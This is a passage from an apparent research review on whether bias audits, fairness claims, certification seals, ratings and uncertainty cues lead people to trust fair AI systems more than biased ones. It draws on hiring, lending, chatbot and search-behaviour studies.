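These participants were not typical members of the public. Most had some knowledge of machine learning. Of the 380 people who began the survey, some never finished it, and the researchers excluded many others for careless or inconsistent answers. The researchers also thought the underlying cancer rates would be too confusing, so they showed participants accuracy figures instead. The study therefore can't show how a job applicant would react to learning that 50% of one group and 37.5% of another were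 qualified. It does suggest that people want to know why groups differ before they decide whether a difference is unfair. Local Law 144 doesn't require audit summaries to explain why groups differ.

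## Do bias reports and audit claims make trust follow fairness?

Few job applicants will read a table of impact ratios. They are more likely to see a line about an audit in an advertisement, a claim that the tool is unbiased, or a news story about its failures. To test whether such statements make trust follow fairness, researchers have to show people both a fair system and an unfair one, and check whether the statements increase how much more people trust the fair one. Many experiments can't test this because they used a single biased system or a fictional one with no results.

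### Claims that hiring is fair

In *Who wants to be hired by AI?*, Xiong and Kim (2025) ran three online experiments with job advertisements from a fictional company that used AI in hiring. Some advertisements added a statement, based on New York City's rules, saying either that a third party audited the company's use of AI or that candidates could get information about that use. People who saw such a statement trusted and liked the company more than people who read only that it used AI.

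Which statement worked better depended on the rest of the advertisement. People favoured the audit when the advertisement mentioned the speed of hiring. When it mentioned unconscious bias, which a bias audit is meant to address, the offer of information did more than the audit to improve trust, attitudes and willingness to speak well of the company. Xiong and Kim report that applicants largely doubt AI's ability to reduce unconscious bias, even when a third party audits it. Applicants may also prefer information because they can judge it for themselves, whereas they have to trust an auditor's judgement.

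The company had no real hiring tool whose fairness could vary, and the audit statement did not give a result. One advertisement read, "We have a third party audit our AI use to ensure ethical hiring practices." An employer with a poor audit result could truthfully say much the same, and these experiments suggest that applicants would trust it more for saying so.

A direct claim of fairness can backfire. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) describes an experiment by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy. Nearly 250 people completed an online job application exercise, then learned whether they had got the role and whether the decision was made by an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm. Who decided made little difference to how fair the decision seemed.

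Some participants also read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. The claim helped when a manager had decided, with or without an algorithm. When an algorithm had decided alone, participants who read the claim thought the decision was less fair than those who didn't read it.

Statistical caution does not explain why participants responded less well to the claim about the tool than to the one about a manager. Applicants did have some reason to doubt the tool. Suppose its 1,000 decisions covered 500 men and 500 women, and 10% of each group got a job. The impact ratio is 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.45, so the tool could still favour men enough to fail the four-fifths rule. But the same calculation applies to a manager with 1,000 decisions. Piercy suggests instead that people think machines can't understand a person's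 experience.

These results are compatible with Xiong and Kim's. Their participants judged a company that let outsiders examine its hiring, while Baumler and Piercy's judged a decision about themselves after a sweeping claim about a machine. Baumler and Piercy's experiment shows that people distrusted the claim, but it doesn't show whether they could tell when it was false, because it did not compare fair and biased algorithms. If applicants distrust every algorithm described this way, an employer with a fair tool gains nothing by truthfully making the claim.

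Piercy concludes that employers are probably better off saying little about AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". A more constructive option is to give applicants a reason for the decision, such as a qualification that they lacked and others had. Applicants in the experiment responded well to this. Unlike an impact ratio, a reason is about the applicant's own case, and the applicant may be able to check it. But an employer could still give a plausible reason for a biased decision.

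### Claims that include a result

Trust can rise or fall when the claim includes a result. Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters*, ran three experiments with 1,382 people. Some read that a hiring algorithm led to more women or members of racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did, and others read that it led to fewer.

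Readers who learned that the algorithm increased these groups' hiring thought it more capable, better intentioned and more honest. They were also more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. The opposite result lowered all of these measures. A report of results can therefore lower trust in a bad tool, which a bare statement about an audit cannot do.

However, the result was only a description. Like an impact ratio, it also left out how the algorithm treated qualified applicants, so readers could not tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

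Comparing an algorithm with humans can make people more willing to accept it, even when nobody has measured its results. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI can seem more acceptable when people think about the weaknesses of human decision-makers. The researchers warn that this can happen even if the AI system is still biased.

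### Diverse data and diverse labellers

Developers can also suggest fairness indirectly, by showing whose faces are in the training data or who labelled them. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (Chen and Sundar, 2024) tested this with 597 people. Signs of racial diversity, in either the data or the labellers' backgrounds, led people to expect fairer treatment and to trust the system more. Chen and Sundar attribute this to a representativeness heuristic, a rule of thumb that associates visible diversity with fair results.

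This experiment did vary the system's performance, which was racially biased for some participants and unbiased for others. Chen and Sundar wanted to know whether diversity cues could make people overlook biased results. They emphasise findings about what people expect from the system, but people with higher expectations may still notice visible failures.

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) suggests that people decide whether an AI system is biased mainly by looking at how it performs. In its three experiments, with 769 people in total, unrepresentative training data did little to alert participants to possible bias in a system that recognises facial expressions.

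If both sets of results hold, people may find diverse training data reassuring but mostly miss the warning in skewed data. The exception was Black participants, who saw more bias in the system when every unhappy face in its training data belonged to a Black person. A developer who tested the display mainly on white users could therefore conclude that nobody notices such patterns.

Chen and Sundar's 597-person experiment also tested an invitation to give feedback, which made people feel more in control. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* reports that the invitation did not significantly change people's willingness to use a biased system. When the system was unbiased, the invitation made people less willing to use it, especially white participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful. On this measure, the invitation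 made trust follow fairness less closely.

### Telling people about a real bias

Disclosing bias is more useful if it changes decisions as well as opinions. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a model the researchers had trained to disadvantage women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, an impact ratio of 0.67.

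Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender, meaning information that partly reveals someone's group. The model counted women's colleges against applicants. Some participants in both conditions also saw a chart of how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

After judging the first ten applicants, everyone read that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw the applicants' universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. In the table, the chart rows compare people who saw the chart with people who did not, before any disclosure. The other rows compare the same people before and after a disclosure. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

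| Bias came through | Information added | Fairness rating of the model | Share of women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Chart | −0.89 | −13 points |
| Gender | Disclosure, no chart | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gender | Disclosure, with chart | No clear change | +8 points |
| University | Chart | No clear change | −7 points |
| University | Disclosure of bias, no chart | No clear change | No clear change |
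| University | Disclosure of bias and proxy, no chart | −0.42 | No clear change |
| University | Disclosure of bias, with chart | −0.43 | +7 points |
| University | Disclosure of bias and proxy, with chart | −0.66 | +10 points |

In the first row, people who saw the chart, which showed that gender had counted against women, rated the model as less fair. But they also accepted fewer women than people who didn't see the chart. A survey of perceived fairness alone would have made the chart seem successful. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

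The disclosures made decisions more equal only when people also had the chart. From the four-fifths result, participants could learn that the model was biased overall, but not which rejections to question. With the chart, they could find a woman whom the model had scored lower because of her gender or college and reconsider her case. Some participants still deferred to the model, and one wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

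Much of this improvement only undid harm caused by the chart. People with both the chart and the disclosures recognised the bias better than people with neither, but their decisions were not significantly more equal. Goyal and colleagues therefore do not recommend adding both if the aim is fairer decisions. If an employer already shows charts, disclosing the bias can reduce the harm they cause.

The model was biased in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted differently to a fair one. They might have overridden a fair model's rejections of women just as often after a similar message. Whether decisions improved also depends on how "better" is defined. The researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid on time less often than men. When the bias came through the university, the full disclosure with a chart made acceptance rates more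 equal but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### When the warning contradicts the evidence

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) compared true and false warnings of bias. In one experiment, 209 people repeatedly chose between two investment robots. A bar chart showed each robot's past returns to men and women. The fair robot had returned 50% to both. The biased one had returned more on average but favoured one gender, for example returning 85% to men and 35% to women.

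In some rounds, a warning above one of the robots read, "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". The researchers sometimes placed it above the biased robot and sometimes above the fair one.

| Warning | Chose the fair robot |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased robot | 54.2% |
| On the fair robot | 25.4% |

People chose the biased robot about 16 percentage points less often when the warning was true, and the fair robot about 13 points less often when it was false. They followed the false warning even though the chart beside it showed equal returns. Gaba and colleagues conclude that being told about bias can matter more than seeing biased results.

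The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on whether the warning is true. If someone put the warning on one of the two robots at random, people would choose the fair robot about 40% of the time, close to the 38% who chose it without a warning. A company could also harm a fair competitor with a false accusation, even if the competitor published its figures.

The biased robot paid more on average, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also lost nothing by choosing badly. The experiment therefore shows how the warning affected hypothetical choices between fairness and profit, but it cannot show whether each choice was right.

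Self-interest also affected how people used the figures. In a larger experiment with 1,326 people and no warnings, among participants who invested for themselves, 17.3% of the men and 26.1% of the women picked the fair robot when the biased one favoured their own gender. Those shares rose to 49.6% and 68.5% when it favoured the other gender. A bias report that names the favoured group could therefore attract some of its members to the biased system.

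In the larger experiment, people chose the fair robot more often when they read the returns in a sentence (49.8%) than when they saw them in a bar chart (34.8%). But a follow-up with more wordings and chart styles, and only two levels of bias, found 41% for text and 43% for charts. There is not yet good reason to prefer either format.

### Changing the model and changing the display

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues varied a model's fairness and then, separately, how visible its bias was. Each participant saw seven decisions about loan applicants, each with a chart showing how much each detail, such as age, sex or education, had counted. Two applicants differed only in sex, and the biased model approved only one of them.

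That model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The researchers trained another to approve similar shares of both, but it was less accurate (79.0% versus 81.4%). People who saw the fairer model perceived less bias and trusted it more, by 0.44 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person who saw the fairer model would report more trust than one who saw the biased model about 62% of the time. Trust followed fairness, but not very closely, considering that the biased model approved men 17 times as often as women.

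The researchers then kept the biased model and changed only the display. One version showed extra graphs when people pointed at a detail, and the other simplified the chart by removing its axes. With the extra graphs, people trusted the model 0.20 standard deviations more and perceived less bias, but their understanding of individual decisions barely differed. This increase in trust was nearly half as large as the increase from making the model fairer.

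Personal outcomes had a much stronger association with trust. In the study's comparison of six existing chart designs, people's trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. Part of this difference may arise because people who already trust a model expect better treatment from it. Even so, a company that surveys only its successful applicants is likely to overestimate how fair its tool seems.

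### Chatbots and image generators

No chatbot experiment appears to have shown users real bias audit results and measured what they did next. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar experiment for future work, in which people learn about a model's political leaning before they talk to it. To test calibration, researchers would need at least two chatbots whose real audit results differed. They could show the results to some users and not to others, and see whether the first group relied less on the more biased chatbot for the audited tasks.

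Research on general information about AI bias is a partial substitute. In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 437 American adults read an essay about either gender bias in generative AI or generative AI in general. They then used a mock image generator to make four pictures of people in each of two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer. The generator showed some participants only men and others two men and two women for each occupation.

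Neither the all-male pictures nor the essay significantly lowered trust in generative AI on average. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce only men in about one of every 256 sets of eight pictures. But the questions were about generative AI as a whole, so participants may reasonably have given little weight to eight pictures from one application.

The combined effect of the essay and the pictures did depend on social pressure. Among people whose friends and colleagues strongly approved of AI, the all-male pictures lowered trust by 0.45 points on a five-point scale for those who had read the general essay, but had no significant effect on those who had read about gender bias. The warning about bias therefore seems to have made this group less responsive to actual bias. Guo, Luo and colleagues suggest that the gender-bias essay conflicted with the approval around these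 readers and left them in a dilemma.

This result is fragile because it comes from a three-way interaction, and the estimates describe people at the extreme end of the approval scale. For people in the middle, the pictures made almost no difference with either essay.

Accusations of political bias have clearer effects on what people accept from a chatbot. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a conversation with ChatGPT lowered agreement with an economic misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong message that the chatbot was biased against their side, the drop was 0.86 points, or 28% smaller. A milder version of the message made the drop 23% smaller. Both versions had significantly more effect than a message about bias that left out which side the chatbot favoured.

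Such a warning can be useful when a chatbot really has been instructed to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that language models can present one side of an issue and can be instructed to persuade. A more specific version told people which answer the chatbot was told to argue for. As the title indicates, the intervention gave people some protection.

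People resisted a helpful chatbot in one study and a manipulative chatbot in the other, so a fall in persuasion alone doesn't show better judgement. To test whether people can tell the difference, an experiment would have to give the same warning about both.

### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

Accurate information can also lead people to trust a biased system. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam required to practise law. The model predicted that all Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

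The model was 93.7% accurate on historical records, because most candidates had passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate, with about 220 fewer mistakes per 20,000 candidates than the model's discriminatory rule.

"Trust junk" is material that makes an explanation more convincing without helping people judge the system. Correll and colleagues randomly assigned 83 people to see one of three amounts of it:

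- The baseline screen showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The second screen added statistics about accuracy.
- The fullest screen also added charts of how the candidate compared with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Nearly all of this was correct but irrelevant to fairness. The charts covered details such as grades, which the model ignored. The profiles of similar candidates were more misleading, because they gave the candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions. This helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail, including the many who had passed.

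Each participant reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether they would pass. The table compares the three groups.

| Measure | Baseline | With accuracy statistics | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rating of racial fairness (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also overrelied on it more, agreeing with 89.3% of its errors compared with 75.3%. They were more satisfied with the explanation, scoring 34.2 compared with 26.4.

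In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender in their comments, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule. Even in the baseline group, the average rating of racial fairness was close to the middle of the scale, perhaps because it was hard to see a pattern in eight separate predictions.

The findings on perceived fairness are less firm than those on trust and agreement. The groups differed significantly only in their ratings of racial fairness, not in their ratings of gender fairness, overall bias or ethics. The fullest screen also added both charts and misleading profiles, so the experiment can't show which did more to persuade people.

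Correll and colleagues used only one model, so they did not test whether the extra detail would raise trust in a fair model by as much. But their model was so discriminatory that trust in it should not have risen. Kaufman and colleagues similarly found that extra graphs raised trust in a biased loan model.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out statistics that would have revealed the model's bias. An audit like those under Local Law 144, which compares combinations of sex and race, would have given Black men an impact ratio of 0. None of the three screens included that figure, so we don't know whether it would have lowered people's trust despite the reassuring statistics.

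## Do seals and overall ratings help people choose better systems?

A certification seal or an overall rating replaces accuracy statistics, charts and impact ratios with a single mark. Like the "tested for bias" badge, this mark can't help the tenant spot a wrong answer. It might help the tenant choose between two chatbots, if better systems earn better marks and people use the marks to choose.

### A missing seal and a low rating

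A product either has a seal or doesn't, and the seal indicates that the product has met a set standard. A rating with several levels, such as a traffic light, also shows how good or bad the product is.

When certification is voluntary, a product may lack a seal because it failed the test or because its maker never applied. Suppose 50 of 100 chatbots would meet a standard, but the makers of only 20 of those 50 apply. Of the 80 chatbots without a seal, 30 would meet the standard. Learning that a chatbot has no seal therefore lowers the chance that it meets the standard only from 50% to about 38%.

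Pfeuffer favours ratings with several levels because even the lowest one shows that someone has assessed the product. But if ratings are voluntary too, a maker who expects the lowest rating can leave the product unrated. In theory, this should not work for long. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic economic argument that when makers can prove quality at no cost, the best ones will do so. Buyers then think less of the rest, so the next best reveal their quality as well, until only the worst do not. The argument depends on buyers treating a lack of disclosure as a bad sign.

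In Pfeuffer's experiment, 100 people from Germany or Austria rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic light showing how well they met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. Better lights raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they would pay. Products with no light got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one.

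Yellow was a sensible guess for a missing rating in the experiment, though Pfeuffer calls this a bias. Each colour appeared equally often, and no maker had chosen to hide a rating. In a voluntary scheme, the same guess would be too generous, because a maker could hide a red rating and get the moderate trust people give a yellow one. This supports Pfeuffer's case for making ratings compulsory.

Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random, so the experiment can't test whether they help people match their trust to a system's quality. But participants followed the lights without knowing how the seven criteria were combined into one colour. In an earlier experiment, Pfeuffer used the same lights to rate only data security and privacy, and found the same pattern for trust and price. If people respond to the colour almost regardless of what it measures, a badly designed rating could influence them as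 much as a good one.

### Which worries a seal can answer

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied a real seal, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label. Before a digital service can receive it, auditors check the service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI for a low-stakes task, such as planning a route, and a high-stakes one, such as hiring. Participants then learned about the seal and rated the same AI again as if it had the seal.

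The seal raised trust by 9.1 points out of 100 for high-stakes tasks and 6.6 for low-stakes ones. A line about a third-party audit also made job applicants trust an employer more. Even with the seal, people trusted AI less for high-stakes tasks (58.5) than they trusted AI without the seal for low-stakes ones (66.7).

In interviews with 12 other people, Scharowski and colleagues found that the seal eased worries about who stores personal data and who else receives it, but did not address questions about accuracy. One interviewee wanted to know whether an AI system had been right 99% of the time or 80%, and some warned that a seal without such figures could lead to "blind trust". The security criterion matched what 11 of the 12 had expected, but the "fair user interaction" criterion matched the expectations of only two.

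In the survey, 214 people said they would be more likely to accept an AI system's decision if the system had the seal, but only 167 agreed that the seal addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 people said the seal would make them more likely to accept a decision but did not agree that it addressed their concerns.

Other experiments have found no such rise in trust. For *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group read only that an automated adviser would invest the money. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the adviser would take their preferences into account. Such a proof can cover every possible customer, not just the cases tried in ordinary testing. A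 fourth group had a certified human adviser.

These differences had almost no effect on trust or on the amount participants invested. Trust changed much more when participants learned whether their investment had succeeded. A single result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, since good advisers sometimes lose money. But the proof covered only whether the adviser followed customers' preferences, so participants had some reason to consider returns too.

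Differences in study design may explain why the results conflict. Scharowski and colleagues' participants rated the same AI with and without a seal, and Pfeuffer's participants saw every colour of light. Tausch and colleagues' participants each saw only one adviser. Similarly, marks on doubtful text raised trust when people compared marked and plain versions, but not when each person saw only one version. Seals may therefore matter more to someone comparing products than to someone already using a product. People who see both versions may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

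Another explanation, which Tausch and colleagues cite, is that a seal adds nothing once a product already seems trustworthy enough. This would fit the larger effect that Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes tasks, where trust started lower.

### Choosing between good and poor systems

People's trust and behaviour can differ, as may have happened with the warnings about flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Erlei and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they measured behaviour, through choices that affected people's pay.

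Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or have one of ten simulated AI systems answer for them. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct, and then the researchers replaced all ten systems so that nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

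Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Every system had two scores, one for accuracy in outside tests and one for the quality of its training data. Good systems scored high on both. Poor systems always scored low on data quality, but a third of them scored high on accuracy, like a product that does well on a benchmark but fails in real use. A low accuracy score therefore always meant a poor system, but a high one could belong to either kind.

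Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw the accuracy scores. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. A final group of 30 people saw both scores, and nine of their systems were poor.

People who saw only names chose poor systems about as often as if they had picked at random, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of poor systems and delegated too rarely when three were poor, but underestimated it and delegated too often when nine were.

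Accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they led people to choose poor systems less often in all three markets. In the table, the two middle columns follow from the experiment's design. The last column shows the extra coins people earned, converted into correct decisions.

| Poor systems | Random system is right | Random high-scoring system is right | Extra correct decisions per ten with accuracy scores |
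|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. When six of the systems were poor, the scores therefore changed delegating from a worse choice than deciding alone to a better one. When nine were poor, three of the four high-scoring systems were still poor, and most people would have done best not to delegate, but they continued to delegate too much. The scores helped people choose between systems but did not help them recognise that they should probably avoid the whole market.

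People who saw both scores avoided poor systems almost entirely. They earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names in the same market, equivalent to about three more correct decisions. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This underreliance cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, or about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

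This group earned about as much on average as people who saw only accuracy scores in the market with three poor systems. Removing poor systems from sale could therefore help users as much as giving them more information about every system.

The experiment made choosing easier than it usually is. Participants knew that a third of poor systems had high accuracy scores, while someone looking at a real seal rarely knows what share of bad products have it. The poor systems were also worse than a coin toss on questions with two possible answers, so using one was unusually costly. If the systems differed less, better information would probably raise earnings by less.

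### What one score hides

Erlei and colleagues' scores did not cover fairness, and a system can be accurate overall while performing poorly for one group. For example, the skin-cancer classifier is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If 90% of the test images show light skin, its overall accuracy is 93.5%, which would have earned a high accuracy score in the experiment.

Combining accuracy and fairness in one rating doesn't solve this if good results on other criteria can make up for unfairness. Suppose a rating averages seven criteria, each scored out of ten. A hiring tool that scores ten on six criteria and two on fairness averages 8.9, while a tool that scores eight on everything averages 8. A rule that no product can be rated above its weakest score would reverse the order, but it would also give the same rating to a tool that scores two on one criterion and a tool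 that scores two on all seven. Showing the scores separately avoids both problems, but the label takes longer to read.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found a similar conflict between speed and detail. They showed 16 people, most of them in technical jobs, prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels looked like the European Union's energy labels, with an overall grade above separate results for properties such as accuracy, power use and robustness. One interviewee said the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". But some could not tell how much accuracy and power use counted towards the overall grade, and one asked what green meant. Another thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinates, when it referred to how well the model copes with deliberately altered images. Eleven of the 16 had trained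 AI models, so the general public would probably find such labels harder to understand.

Several interviewees liked the idea of setting the weights themselves. A job applicant could then make fairness count for more than speed. But if makers can also set the weights for the label they publish, they can pick ones that raise their product's rating.

What a label includes can also affect what people consider. Interviewees talked more about power use after seeing it on the label than when discussing their needs beforehand. A rating that includes fairness might likewise make people think about fairness, even if they disagree with how heavily it is weighted.

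### Bought and imitated seals

Even without a seal or an audit, a maker can improve some impressions of its AI by calling it "trustworthy". In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

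Real seals become less informative as more poor products obtain them. If a share *g* of good systems and a share *b* of poor ones have a seal, the seal multiplies the odds that a system is good by *g*/*b*. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, all good systems and a third of poor ones had a high accuracy score, so a high score tripled the odds that a system was good. With four good systems and six poor ones, two-thirds of the high-scoring systems were good.

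If the makers of two more poor systems bought a high score, half of the high-scoring systems would be poor, and one picked at random would be right 52.5% of the time. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone would now do worse by trusting the score. If all six poor systems had a high score, it would not help buyers tell good systems from poor ones. Buyers might not notice, given that Pfeuffer's participants followed lights assigned at random.

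Scharowski and colleagues note that this kind of misuse already happens with the CE mark, which is meant to show that a product meets European Union requirements but appears on some products that do not. The misuse has led to additional quality seals, which confuse consumers. One interviewee complained that organic food already has so many labels that shoppers can hardly tell them apart.

People therefore care who awards a seal. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to do it, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees also liked the idea of an independent central body, but struggled to name one. Some feared that makers could bribe or trick such a body. Others preferred a published test that anyone could repeat, which would make a false result easier to expose, although makers could still tune their systems to the test.

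A genuine seal can also go out of date. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years and requires two further audits during that period. A chatbot's maker may replace the underlying model several times in those three years, so the tenant could see a seal that auditors awarded to a different model.

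## What do people do with these cues in everyday use?

Participants in an experiment usually know they are there to judge an answer, so they have some reason to look at the label, mark or link beside it. In everyday use, people can ignore these cues. Surveys, chat transcripts and browsing records give some idea of how often they do, but the figures vary greatly.

### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and looking at what other internet users had written. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident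 about health advice. People may value a confidence rating if they are shown one but rarely think to ask for it.

In a smaller survey, a far larger share of people said they always checked AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively, and 11% never did. Part of the difference may come from the questions. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, and someone who always checks may not use the same step every time. Ryser and colleagues also recruited partly through their university, where people may have more reason to check.

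In the smaller survey, Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who said they always verified AI output also admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. These participants may not have thought of a summary as something to verify.

In the same survey, 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some participants who had never heard of hallucinations lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. People who already expected mistakes had little reason to change their trust, so unchanged trust is not necessarily poorly calibrated. About one in ten participants described adjusting their trust to the situation, such as trusting ChatGPT with everyday questions but not with important ones.

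### What people type

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the largest record of how users respond to chatbot answers. It covers 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. One contains chats that people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release.

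A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups:

- *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction.
- *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either.
- The last group held messages that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation.

Excluding the last group, users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. A human reviewer assessed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" and 81% of the "accepting". The reviewer did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

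Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without certain features, adjusting for factors such as topic, model and answer length. The table shows how the ratios of checking to accepting and of challenging to accepting changed when a feature was present. If users normally checked 15 answers for every 100 they accepted, a figure of 1.47 would mean about 22 checks for every 100 accepted answers.

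| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to do what the user asked | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Disclaimer about the answer's limits | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expression of strong confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

Most features were associated with more scrutiny of both kinds, but they may not have caused it. A chatbot may add a disclaimer when a question is hard to answer, and users may then question the answer because it is poor, not because of the disclaimer. Many objections to refusals are probably complaints about not getting help rather than doubts about accuracy.

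Expressed uncertainty had a small association with users' scrutiny, although first-person doubt clearly improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. Expressed uncertainty may matter more for some tasks. When users asked for technical help, they checked uncertain answers slightly more (ratio 1.08) and challenged them less (0.86). An admission of doubt might lead someone repairing a computer to ask a question before calling the answer wrong.

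In the combined data, users were also more likely to check or challenge answers that contained a web address, with ratios of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. But these estimates came from a model that adjusted more coarsely for which AI system had answered. Among the publicly shared chats alone, the ratio for checking was 1.15, and the data were compatible with no association.

Overall, the features were weak predictors of what a user would do next, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better predictors, with an AUC of 0.59. Scrutiny was also concentrated in some conversations. Users questioned about 70% or more of the answers in the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges.

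Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, contain less visible checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%, even though they had several chances to do so in each conversation. These rates are probably lower partly because Biswas and Lin counted any correction or objection, however small, and left out messages that did not engage with a claim. People may also be more likely to share a conversation publicly if they argued with the chatbot.

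When Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that users may have checked less because polished work seems finished, or because they tested it elsewhere. Running a program is often a better check than asking the chatbot whether the program works.

### What people click

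Browsing records show some of the checking that doesn't appear in transcripts. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults during March 2025, using tracking software the participants had installed. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the usual results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of their visits to pages with one.

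Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for search wording and individual habits. But Google may show summaries for questions that a short answer settles, in which case stopping there would be sensible.

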